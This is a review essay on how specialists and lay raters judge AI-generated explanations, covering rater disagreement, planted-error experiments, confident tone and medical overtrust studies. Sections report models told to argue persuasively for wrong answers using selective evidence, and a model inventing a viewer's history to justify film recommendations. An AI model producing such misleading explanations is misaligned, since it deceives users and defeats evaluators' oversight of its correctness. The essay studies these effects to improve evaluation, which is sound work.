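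The model made mistakes when explaining feature importance. The original chart had a reversed axis, so that its bars matched what the user would consider a good or bad outcome. The model had instructions about the direction but sometimes followed the usual convention instead and treated blue bars as negative. The non-specialists scored these answers almost a point higher than the specialists did, as one would expect if the non-specialists missed some of the mistakes.

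Even here, the non-specialists rated the template higher for correctness, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Feustel and colleagues suggest that the non-specialists marked the model down because its answers, unlike the templates, didn't refer to the chart. They still preferred the model's answers more often overall, so collecting only preferences would not have revealed their doubts about correctness.

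### Missing charts and few raters

Some participants never saw the SHAP charts because of a technical fault, and an error in the form let others skip ratings. Only three specialists and four non-specialists completed all 20 exchanges. The researchers filled the gaps by having more raters score particular kinds of explanation, which left the specialists' ratings unevenly spread. Specialists gave 40 ratings to the model's counterfactual answers but only 20, or four per exchange, to its feature-importance answers. If each kind of explanation counted equally, the specialists' average for the model would be 3.71 instead of 3.82, slightly below the non-specialists' 3.79.

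The significance tests treat every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave many. One unusually strict person can shift a group's average, so the p-values are probably too small. If people's average scores typically vary by half a point around their group's mean, the difference between the averages of nine specialists and eleven non-specialists has a standard error of about 0.22. Chance would then rarely produce the gap of 0.95 on the templates, but the near-tie on the model's text is compatible with a true difference of 0.4 in either direction.

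The raters also disagreed within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was 0.02 among specialists and 0.04 among non-specialists, even though Feustel and colleagues used only the three most consistent raters in each group. For coherence, it was 0.47 and 0.49. Alpha can be low when scores cluster near the top of the scale, and the specialists gave the templates about 4.5 on average. But this probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. On counterfactual explanations, the specialists' alpha was −0.19 although their average score for the model was well below the top, so they seem to have marked down different answers. They agreed most on feature importance, where alpha was 0.30. The averages are therefore better evidence about the model's text as a whole than about which of its explanations were wrong.

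### Comparing groups without an answer key

Feustel and colleagues did not report an independent count of the errors in the model's answers. Without one, readers cannot tell from a difference between two groups' ratings which group is right. Suppose that specialists approve 60% of a model's explanations and non-specialists approve 80%. This would happen if 60% of the explanations were correct, the specialists made no mistakes, and the non-specialists approved every correct explanation and half of the incorrect ones. It would also happen if 80% were correct, the non-specialists made no mistakes, and the specialists rejected all the incorrect explanations and a quarter of the correct ones.

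In the earlier notation, each group gives one equation, $m = f + (s-f)p$. With two groups there are two equations but five unknowns: the share of correct explanations $p$, and each group's own $s$ and $f$.

Comparing the ratings of specialists and non-specialists doesn't show which group is right. Trusting the specialists is usually sensible, but it is an assumption. Researchers can avoid this assumption by planting errors in the explanations, because they then know where the errors are. They can also ask raters for their reasons. If a rater names a specific mistake, someone else can check whether it is one.

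### What raters say decided the matter

One specialist in the study by Xu and colleagues objected to a human-written answer that said blood thinners break down clots, which they don't do. Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the specialists' written reasons with 50 comments by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and cited documents. They recorded which of nine qualities each comment mentioned and whether that quality had decided the choice.

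Specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times in their comments, and crowdworkers mentioned it 20 times. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the specialists' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or on specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common decisive reason in both groups, and they cited it equally often. That makes sense for these questions, many of which came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

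The two groups are hard to compare directly because they judged different answers to different questions. The specialists had to give reasons and wrote 174 words on average, while comments were optional for the crowdworkers and averaged 46 words. The specialists' form also included questions about factual errors, completeness and irrelevant material, so some of them may have mentioned accuracy and completeness only because of those questions. Crowdworkers cited conciseness and specificity more often even though they wrote much less, so length can't explain that difference, but the different instructions might.

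The two groups also meant different things by accuracy. One crowdworker marked down an answer because it called pi bonds the weakest kind, "which its sources don't state". A person can check an answer against its cited documents this way without knowing any chemistry. The check can catch an invented claim but not a false one that the documents also contain. The specialist who objected to the claim about blood thinners relied on knowledge of how these drugs work.

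It is not clear that specialists were less attracted to length than crowdworkers. Specialists chose the longer answer in 68% of pairs, while the WebGPT crowdworkers chose it in 52% of pairs that compared a person's answer with the model's and in 57% of pairs with two model answers. The specialists' preference need not be a bias, since a longer answer may cover more and they said they valued completeness.

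For some questions in the same data, the specialists chose between two answers from Reddit, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. Upvotes are a rough measure of public opinion, so these choices provide another comparison with non-specialists. The specialists often agreed with the public, picking the more popular answer 62% of the time on average, with 80% in history and 77% in biology but only 40% in technology. Each field had only ten such pairs, except history, which had five.

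The specialists also preferred GPT-3's answer to a popular human one 62% of the time, so knowing the subject did not make them hostile to the model, even though it was early and error-prone. They preferred its answer 90% of the time in economics and law, but only 24% of the time in history, where the human answers were much longer.

### When specialists want different things

In the four fields with more than one specialist, Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for history, 0.52 for biology, 0.50 for physics and 0.40 for economics. Two specialists in the same field chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for the WebGPT raters on their own questions. The written reasons help explain the cases where specialists disagreed.

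In one case, two physics specialists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One answer described ocean waves colliding and combining into a new pattern. One specialist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse while sound waves are longitudinal, with the air moving back and forth along the direction of travel. The other chose it because the analogy made the idea easy to grasp.

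Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement doesn't mean that one of the specialists has failed. That seems right in the loudspeaker case. But we can't tell from the preference alone whether the specialist who liked the ocean comparison noticed the technical flaw and decided it didn't matter, or missed it.

*Flawed but Memorable* (2026) describes a study by Lee and Song in which primary school teachers and sixth-grade pupils compared explanations of programming concepts by AI and by human instructors. Both groups looked for clarity, relatability and teaching value, but their preferences differed. The teachers favoured AI explanations of simple sequences and conditions, and human explanations of more complex structures such as loops.

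### Writing the criteria

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) gave specialists and non-specialists the same questions, which removed one weakness of the earlier comparison. Participants wrote criteria for a good answer rather than rating answers, first after reading only the question and again after reading three answers by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Five dietitians and five people who had received dietary advice worked on nutrition questions, while five mathematics teachers and five people who had received tutoring worked on algebra questions. Five language models also wrote criteria.

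One question was about choosing a breakfast cereal. A dietitian said that recommended cereals must have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A non-specialist wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts, which an answer could do and still recommend a bad cereal. The output of one model included a requirement for a detailed assessment of the added sugar but set no limit on the amount.

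The non-specialists wrote no criteria about the safety of diets, either before or after seeing the answers, and this omission is more revealing than their emphasis on presentation. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 such criteria before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which alternates high and low carbohydrate intake, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The non-specialists read the same answers, but none of their criteria would have penalized such a recommendation.

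Szymanski and colleagues also report that non-specialists care more about layout and ease of understanding. This is true of the criteria the raters wrote before seeing any answers, but much less true of those they wrote afterward. The dietitians began with no criteria about understandability and then wrote an average of 4.2, compared with 1.8 from the non-specialists. The teachers began with no criteria about formatting and ended with an average of 1.8, compared with 1.6 from the non-specialists. Specialists may take readability for granted until they read a badly written answer.

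Specialists sometimes wanted an answer to contain less information than a model required. One model's requirements included an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term. A teacher thought a hint should stop after the first step, while a model's requirements included the next steps. A rater who treats extra information as a sign of quality would score the worse answers higher, by the specialists' standards.

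The number of criteria on a topic does not show how important they are, since one rule about a dangerous diet may matter more than four about wording. With five people in each group, one person who writes many criteria can also change an average considerably. Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether scores based on the specialists' criteria would be more accurate. Their results are better evidence of what each group thinks to look for than of which problems it would find.

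### Comparisons with newer models

Several recent studies use stronger models, but few give specialists and non-specialists the same questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten non-specialists rated the same 90 answers to medical questions from Reddit. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote 30 of the answers. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the non-specialists rated all three models favourably and almost equally.

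The non-specialists scored how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed, while the physicians scored medical qualities such as accuracy and urgency. The non-specialists' scores therefore don't show that they couldn't tell the models apart. All three models may have been equally readable, and physicians might have said so if they had been asked to rate readability. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which may have lowered its completeness score.

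Trustworthiness is the closest of the non-specialists' scales to correctness. Non-specialists trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. They also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any model, so neither group had many obvious fabrications to catch.

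*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Participants rated how confident they would be in following advice about abuse that involves phones, accounts or other technology, and how difficult the advice would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those experts considered imperfect. Flawed advice can be just as easy to follow as good advice, so this is weak evidence about whether participants would have recognised the flaws.

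In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people and health professionals rated answers on the same four scales. The young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and useful than answers written by professionals, while the health professionals' ratings of the two sets of answers did not differ significantly on any scale. None of the scales measured correctness. The young people were closer to the intended readers, so they may be better judges of what was useful.

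*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test, although its subject was emotional support, not technical explanation. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public looked for the same behaviours in GPT-5.6's replies to people in distress. One was endorsement, which covers agreeing with someone's account of why things happened or with their moral judgement of other people. Endorsement is easy to overlook because it can sound like ordinary sympathy.

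Both clinical raters found endorsement in 30 instances. A majority of the non-specialists who judged each reply found it in only 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%), even though the form described what to look for. Where both clinical raters found none, the non-specialists agreed 86% of the time.

But the clinical raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement, with a kappa of only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting behaviour. Counting only the cases on which they agreed probably left out the hardest ones, so the 60% may overstate how well the non-specialists did. It may also reflect an idea of endorsement that the two raters shared, since what counts as endorsement is less clearly a matter of fact than whether blood thinners dissolve clots.

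Non-specialists sometimes report a quality more often than specialists do. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares the two groups' judgements of supportive conversations. In one collection, crowdworkers found strong signs that the listener had understood the speaker in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%. A group's lack of training is not enough to predict whether it will report a quality too often or too rarely.

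Experts rated programming hints more generously than students did in *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (2025). Both groups judged 139 hints and disagreed about 48. In 37 of those, the experts rated the hint as high-quality while the student found it unhelpful. Agreement was 65%, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26. The experts were applying a rubric and the students were stuck on an exercise, so they could both be right, since a hint can be accurate and well written without helping the student who asked for it.

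General expertise may not change how broadly people interpret a technical claim. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted scientific conclusions more narrowly than members of the public did, but experts in other fields did not differ significantly from the public.

Smaller differences in knowledge can matter too. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes "near-experts" from "deep experts", whose knowledge matches the question more closely. Both groups reviewed cases in which a model judge's verdict on an answer's relevance differed from their own. They insisted on their own verdict about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts were significantly more likely to switch to the model's verdict, while deep experts generally treated the difference as a matter of opinion. If raters see a model's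 verdict before settling on their own, near-experts may repeat its mistakes.

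## Experiments that plant errors or change the style

Researchers who plant errors in explanations know which explanations are wrong, unlike those who only compared groups of raters. They can therefore measure $s$, the rate at which raters approve sound explanations, and $f$, the rate at which they approve spoiled ones. Similarly, researchers can test the effect of style by making an explanation longer or more confident without making it more correct.

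### A long wrong answer against a short right one

Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 everyday questions. Six versions were about 100 words long. Of these, one was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing severity, one had spelling mistakes and one had bad grammar. The other six followed the same pattern at half the length. Wu and Aji then read every answer and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed its instructions, for example where it had left out the errors.

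One question was how to deal with stress. The correct answer recommended exercise, sleep and meditation. The version with minor errors advised sleeping for 10 hours, and the version with major errors recommended 10 cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

The Elo ratings below come from crowdworkers and from the people Wu and Aji called experts, who could have a master's degree in any subject.

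| Version | Crowdworkers | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowdworkers rated long answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.58 for the long answers. The "experts" rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.69 for the short answers.

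The "experts" penalized short answers about as much as the crowdworkers did. Halving a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points among the crowdworkers and 133 among the "experts". The groups differed more over major errors. Several of these lowered a long answer's rating by 66 points among the crowdworkers and 270 among the "experts". A single minor error made little difference to either group's ratings. A preference for the longer of two correct answers isn't necessarily a bias, since 100 words can hold more good advice than 50.

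Raters don't need a degree to doubt Floga, so these results probably reflect diligence more than subject knowledge. The "experts'" ratings are also imprecise, because they judged only 200 pairs and each version came up about 33 times. A rough calculation gives each rating a standard error of around 50 points, which makes the 137-point gap about twice its standard error and the 270-point gap nearly four times. The crowdworkers' ratings are much more precise because they rest on 880 comparisons per version.

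Wu and Aji also collected separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, crowdworkers gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955. They had evidently missed the errors or not looked for them, rather than noticed them and cared more about length. The "experts" were good at identifying errors on this scale, though not perfect.

Both groups also rated the long correct answers as more accurate than the short correct ones, by 93 points among crowdworkers and 140 among "experts". Separate scales let raters report the errors they have noticed but don't make them notice more. Wu and Aji found that these scales did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

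### Medical errors written to order

In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested subject knowledge more directly. They gave GPT-3.5 health questions and their correct answers, and told it to write plausible-sounding wrong answers. In one of these, the main cause of pneumonia was long exposure to cold, and too much dairy could contribute.

Thirty specialists and thirty laypeople judged whether answers were wrong. Each specialist had at least a bachelor's degree in health or medicine, while the laypeople had no background in either. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, and three people from each group saw each of the 500 answers in the sample.

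The questions came from three collections. HealthQA contains short questions that medical experts wrote to go with articles on a health website. MedicationQA contains the public's questions about drugs. LiveQA has longer questions, averaging 42 words, that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. In one, an airport worker with shingles asked when it would be safe to go back to work.

| Collection | Accuracy: specialists | Accuracy: laypeople | Accuracy of calling every answer wrong | $s-f$: specialists | $s-f$: laypeople |
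|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| MedicationQA | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| LiveQA | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Accuracy here is the share of verdicts that match the reference labels. Specialists were more accurate than laypeople on all three collections. But about three quarters of the answers in the full collections contained planted errors. If the sample had the same mixture, a person who called every answer wrong without reading any would have been more accurate than the laypeople on all three collections and more accurate than the specialists on two.

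A fairer measure gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and catching wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues report macro-recall, the average of the rates at which raters do each. If $R$ is the macro-recall, then $s - f = 2R - 1$, which gives the last two columns of the table. Someone who called every answer wrong would have an $s - f$ of 0.

By this measure, both groups did better than guessing, and the specialists' lead was largest on questions about drugs. If one model were correct 20 percentage points more often than another on drug questions, the gap would be about 9 points in the specialists' verdicts and about 4 in the laypeople's. On the long questions from the public, both groups were close to guessing.

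Some of the specialists' advantage may have come from knowing where to look for information, as well as from their medical knowledge. The form asked raters to name any resource they had looked at, so they were free to search. Specialists said they had combined what they already knew with sites such as UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians, and the website of Britain's National Health Service.

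### Who checked the answer key?

GPT-3.5 may not always have made the kind of error it was told to make, so Agarwal and colleagues had 30 medical specialists check the labels. The specialists judged 500 answers in ten batches of 50, with three specialists and two hours for each batch. The test of the specialists' accuracy had the same numbers, and its description refers back to the same procedure, so the study apparently measured the specialists' accuracy against labels they had validated themselves.

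If so, the study used the same verdicts to validate the labels and to measure the specialists' accuracy. When a specialist disagreed with a label, either could have been wrong, and no third party decided which. Laypeople had no say in validating the labels, so any correction made after the check would have favoured the specialists.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Agarwal and colleagues report an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 between the specialists and the labels. If three quarters of the answers contain errors, a kappa that high on a yes-or-no question requires about 93% agreement. But the specialists' average accuracy across the three collections, weighted by size, was only about 76%. The two figures cannot both describe the same yes-or-no verdicts against the same labels.

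Some labels are also debatable. One question asked what hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, and one answer was "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." The study counts this as an error because it doesn't properly answer the question. A rater who found nothing false in it and accepted it would be scored as wrong. Such cases would affect both groups, so the difference between specialists and laypeople is more trustworthy than either group's score.

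### Small fabrications and a one-line warning

Untrained readers also miss many errors on subjects that need no medical knowledge. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer general questions truthfully and then rewrite the answers with minor or major fabrications. In one example, the minor version changed a colour from white to pale violet, while the major version changed it to neon green and called this a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

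Each of 419 readers rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. Six answers were genuine, six were minor fabrications and six were major fabrications. The genuine answers averaged 3.99, the minor fabrications 3.21 and the major ones 2.43, so the readers could tell the three kinds apart to some degree. But they gave a 1 or 2 to only 29% of the minor fabrications and 53% of the major ones. They gave a 4 or 5 to 72% of the genuine answers.

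Nahar and colleagues put chance at 40%, because two of the five scores counted as correct. By that standard, readers did worse than chance on minor fabrications. The comparison is a little unfair, because the middle score meant "unsure" and counted as a miss, so readers who knew nothing about the questions and said so every time would have scored zero.

About half of the readers saw a warning with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information. They caught 32% of the minor fabrications and 57% of the major ones, compared with 25% and 48% among readers who saw no warning. The warning didn't lower their ratings of genuine answers. It contained no information about the subject, so some of the misses must have come from a lack of suspicion.

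Readers could also click "like" or "dislike", and they liked 52% of the minor fabrications and 71% of the genuine answers. The warning increased dislikes but had no significant effect on likes, so people can apparently grow more doubtful about an answer without becoming less inclined to approve of it.

Specialists also catch large errors more easily than small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in some of a model's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Checking a score is different from checking an explanation, but here too a detection rate means little unless the size of the error is known.

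### Arguing for the wrong answer

An explanation can also mislead without containing a false statement. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave models 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. For each question, they picked a wrong answer and told the models to convince people that it was definitely right.

Crowdworkers scored how convincing the wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, with and without the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average score from 2.96 to 3.53, Claude's from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. Crowdworkers also gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 for factual correctness and 4.85 for fluency.

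The score of 4.68 is weaker evidence of widespread false approval than it seems, because the wrong answers were second-best answers that Ajwani and colleagues considered only slightly worse than the right ones. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation supporting "trouble", while the other options included "control". An explanation of why governments run into trouble might be entirely true, even if "trouble" is not the best answer.

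Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to classify the persuasive tactics, and it found selective evidence in 79% of GPT-4's explanations for these questions. A rater who checked such an explanation sentence by sentence might find no errors. To see the problem, the rater would have to know which facts it left out.

The three models' results are hard to compare because crowdworkers' ratings differed between batches even before they read any explanations. The questions were the same, so the wrong answers should have seemed equally convincing in each batch, but the average ratings ranged from 2.96 to 3.74. This gap is larger than the effect of any model's explanations. The rise within each batch is better evidence that the explanations made wrong answers more convincing, but the experiment did not include explanations of correct answers. If those would have raised ratings even more, the explanations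 might have helped people on balance.

### More words and more confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people both right and wrong answers from language models without planting any errors. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The researchers could study the models' own mistakes because all the questions had known answers.

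In the main experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers opened with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, while the versions without reasons had about nine words. Each question appeared in all nine combinations of tone and length about equally often, so neither was a clue to correctness.

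Confident wording considerably raised people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct. Longer explanations also raised these estimates, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.57 for answers without reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is A", and 0.54 for answers with long explanations. The statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference between the two.

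Most participants did not know the subjects of the exam questions. When they had to choose an answer themselves, they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The study had no group of specialists, so it doesn't show how much knowing the subject would have helped.

The study by Steyvers and colleagues also shows that paying attention to tone can be sensible. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, well above the 0.59 or 0.60 that people reached with ordinary explanations. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, hesitant for doubtful answers and confident for likely ones, people were better at telling right from wrong. A confident tone misleads raters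 when it is unrelated to accuracy, as it was by design in the main experiment.

Crowdworkers who mark errors also respond to tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compares crowdworkers' marks with expert annotations of the same kind of output. The crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors and were less likely to identify them in assertive answers. Tone is hard to change on its own, though. Instructions to write less assertively also raised the share of answers that wrongly refused the request from 3.5% to 24%.

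### Invented reasons for recommending a film

Some explanations are persuasive even when the model could not have known the truth. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) used a program that recommends films by following links between them, such as a shared genre. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, explain the recommendations to viewers. In the baseline condition, the model received the link that had led to the film. In another, it received neither the link nor the viewer's history, and it made up a history or a favourite genre.

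In an online study, 216 people each rated eight explanations on six five-point scales, including how satisfying, transparent and persuasive they were. Of the five kinds tested, the baseline explanations had the lowest average, 3.12, and those written without the link or the history had the highest, 3.63. Explanations based on the viewer's real history but not the link averaged between 3.49 and 3.57.

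The true baseline explanations were also the shortest, usually a single sentence of about 28 words. Across the explanations, ratings rose with word count (correlation 0.46) and fell as the text became easier to read (−0.31). The true explanations might have scored better if they had been longer, so we cannot attribute the half-point gap to the invention itself. The lower scores for easy text are the opposite of what processing fluency alone would predict. Perhaps people took dense detail as a sign of substance, as some readers do with jargon.

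These raters could not have known the real reason the program chose the film, however careful they were. They imagined themselves as another viewer, saw only three films from that viewer's history and had no record of how the program had made its choice. None of the six scales asked whether the explanation was true. Expertise in cinema or recommendation software would have helped little without that record.

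Oshchepkov and Tommasel describe a related problem in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, another 2026 study, which used a model judge instead of people. One of their three recommenders offered everyone the most popular items. Template explanations of its choices scored only 1.93 out of 5 for music and 2.34 for films. When GPT-4.1 mini explained the same kind of recommendation in the voice of a critic, the score rose to 4.18 for both. Scores for personalized recommendations were not much higher, at 4.34 to 4.51.

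The judge was also GPT-4.1 mini, so it may have favoured its own writing. It gave the critic-style explanations of popular items more than 4.5 for accuracy. The accuracy scale measured whether an explanation was consistent with the user's known preferences. An explanation that correctly names someone's favourite genre can score well on that scale and still be wrong about why the program recommended the film.

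### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The kind of error planted in an answer depends on the instructions for planting it. The minor errors in Wu and Aji's answers were mainly made-up names and wrong numbers, and Nahar and colleagues wanted their major fabrications to be noticeable. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, scientists examined real answers from a model, and many found answers that got a basic principle wrong or mixed up technical concepts. An outsider could easily miss such a mistake, as in the answer about aircraft noise.

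The planted errors also came from models far weaker than those of late 2026. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, physicians found hardly any invented facts in the newer models' answers. The errors that remain in current models' explanations are probably harder to notice than the error about ten cups of coffee a day. If so, raters at any level of expertise would catch a smaller share of them than these experiments suggest.

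Subtler errors could widen the gap between specialists and non-specialists if non-specialists start missing them first, or narrow it if specialists miss them too. Knowledge makes no difference when everyone catches an error or everyone misses it. It matters most for errors in between, such as the claim about ulcerative colitis and greasy stools.

The proportion of wrong answers is also unrealistically high, at two thirds in the study by Nahar and colleagues and about three quarters in MEDHALU. Suppose raters reject 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If three quarters of the answers are wrong, about 95% of their rejections are justified. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, that falls to about 27%. Raters who look excellent in the experiment could therefore raise mostly false alarms about a good model. They may also become less watchful when errors are rare, since the warning in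 Nahar and colleagues' study showed that suspicion affects how many errors people catch.

Researchers could make planted errors more realistic by collecting mistakes that specialists have found in current models' explanations and pairing each one with a corrected version. They would still know where the errors were, but the collection would leave out every mistake the specialists had missed. Steyvers and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions with known answers, but this method checks only the final answer, so an explanation that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

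## Users judging real answers in medicine, programming and law

The mistakes in a model's answer to a real question are not planted, so someone has to find them before anyone can count how many a user misses. That person may be wrong or biased. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the results can depend on who looks for the mistakes.

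### GPT-3 beside the doctors

For *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), Shekar and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, where registered doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians judged whether GPT-3's answers were accurate, and their verdicts were used to label 56% of the answers "high accuracy" and 44% "low accuracy". The researchers picked 30 answers of each kind, added 30 of the doctors' answers, and showed a random selection to about 300 members of the public in three experiments.

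One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. The answer sounds cautious, and a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to doubt it.

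In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and rated other qualities from 1 to 5.

| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
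| Understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

If the labels are right, these users approved 95% of accurate answers ($s = 0.95$) and 87% of inaccurate ones ($f = 0.87$). Because $s-f$ is only 0.08, a model that was correct 20 percentage points more often than another would have an approval rate less than 2 points higher. The difference between 95% and 87% could also be due to chance (p = 0.12). The word "valid" is vague too, and some users may have applied it to any answer that addressed the question.

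The doctors' answers scored lower despite being slightly longer on average, at 47 words compared with 44 for the high-accuracy answers and 40 for the low-accuracy ones. Scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly, but people found the doctors harder to understand. They may have marked down hasty writing. One doctor's published answer, about taping fingers, is hard to follow and contains several typing errors, which would not show up in a formula based on the length of words and sentences. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), respondents said they trusted AI's health information partly because it was simple, well structured and objective in tone.

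Shekar and colleagues also warn that people would follow potentially harmful advice and seek unnecessary medical attention, but the study offers little evidence for this. The physicians rated the accuracy, completeness and strength of the answers, but not whether the answers were harmful or whether the patient needed care. People said they would seek medical attention about equally often after all three kinds of answer.

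### Who decided that an answer was inaccurate?

The four physicians judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, replying yes (3 points), maybe (2) or no (1). "Maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. A total of 9 points or less counted as "low accuracy". One yes and three maybes add up to 9, so an answer could be labeled low accuracy even if no physician had found anything false in it.

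The physicians also knew that a language model had written the answers. Three of them later rated the doctors' answers too, again knowing the source, and the group rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower than the doctors' on accuracy, completeness and strength (how definite the advice was). Six other physicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Their ratings of GPT-3 and the doctors did not differ significantly on any of the three qualities.

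Shekar and colleagues conclude that the first group was biased against AI. That is plausible, but the two groups were different people, and physicians often disagree for reasons unrelated to the source. The first group also rated GPT-3's answers before the doctors' answers, so its standards may have changed in between. Randomly assigning physicians to see or not see the source would have been a better test.

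If the first group was too harsh, some "low-accuracy" answers were acceptable and the public was right to approve them. But harsh labeling probably can't explain the whole result. If half of the low-accuracy answers were fine and people approved 95% of those, they must still have approved 79% of the inaccurate ones to reach 87% overall. The labels may exaggerate the rate of false approval, but most of them would have to be wrong for the true rate to be acceptably low.

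### Patients who preferred physicians

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients rated replies from a chatbot and from physicians to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted both about equally on requests for general education, but trusted the chatbot less on medical decisions. For those messages, 49% of the ratings for the chatbot were "not trustworthy" or "slightly trustworthy", compared with 7% of those for the physicians.

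*Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports an even stronger preference for physicians' answers to real questions about drug treatment. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level each preferred the physician's response in at least 97% of 70 cases. The expert reported factual errors in 56% of ChatGPT's responses, the beginner in 46% and the advanced evaluator in 33%. The expert also reported the most errors in the physicians' responses, at 17%, so some of the difference may reflect the expert's strictness. These results suggest that non-specialists do not always prefer a chatbot's answer, and that their preference depends on the kind of question and the quality of the human answer it is compared with.

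### Telling people who wrote the answer

Knowing the source could change these ratings, but most people in the study by Shekar and colleagues could not identify it. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or a model had written each answer, and they were right 50% to 53% of the time. They were about equally confident in right and wrong guesses. The high ratings for unlabelled GPT-3 answers are therefore unlikely to come from enthusiasm for AI.

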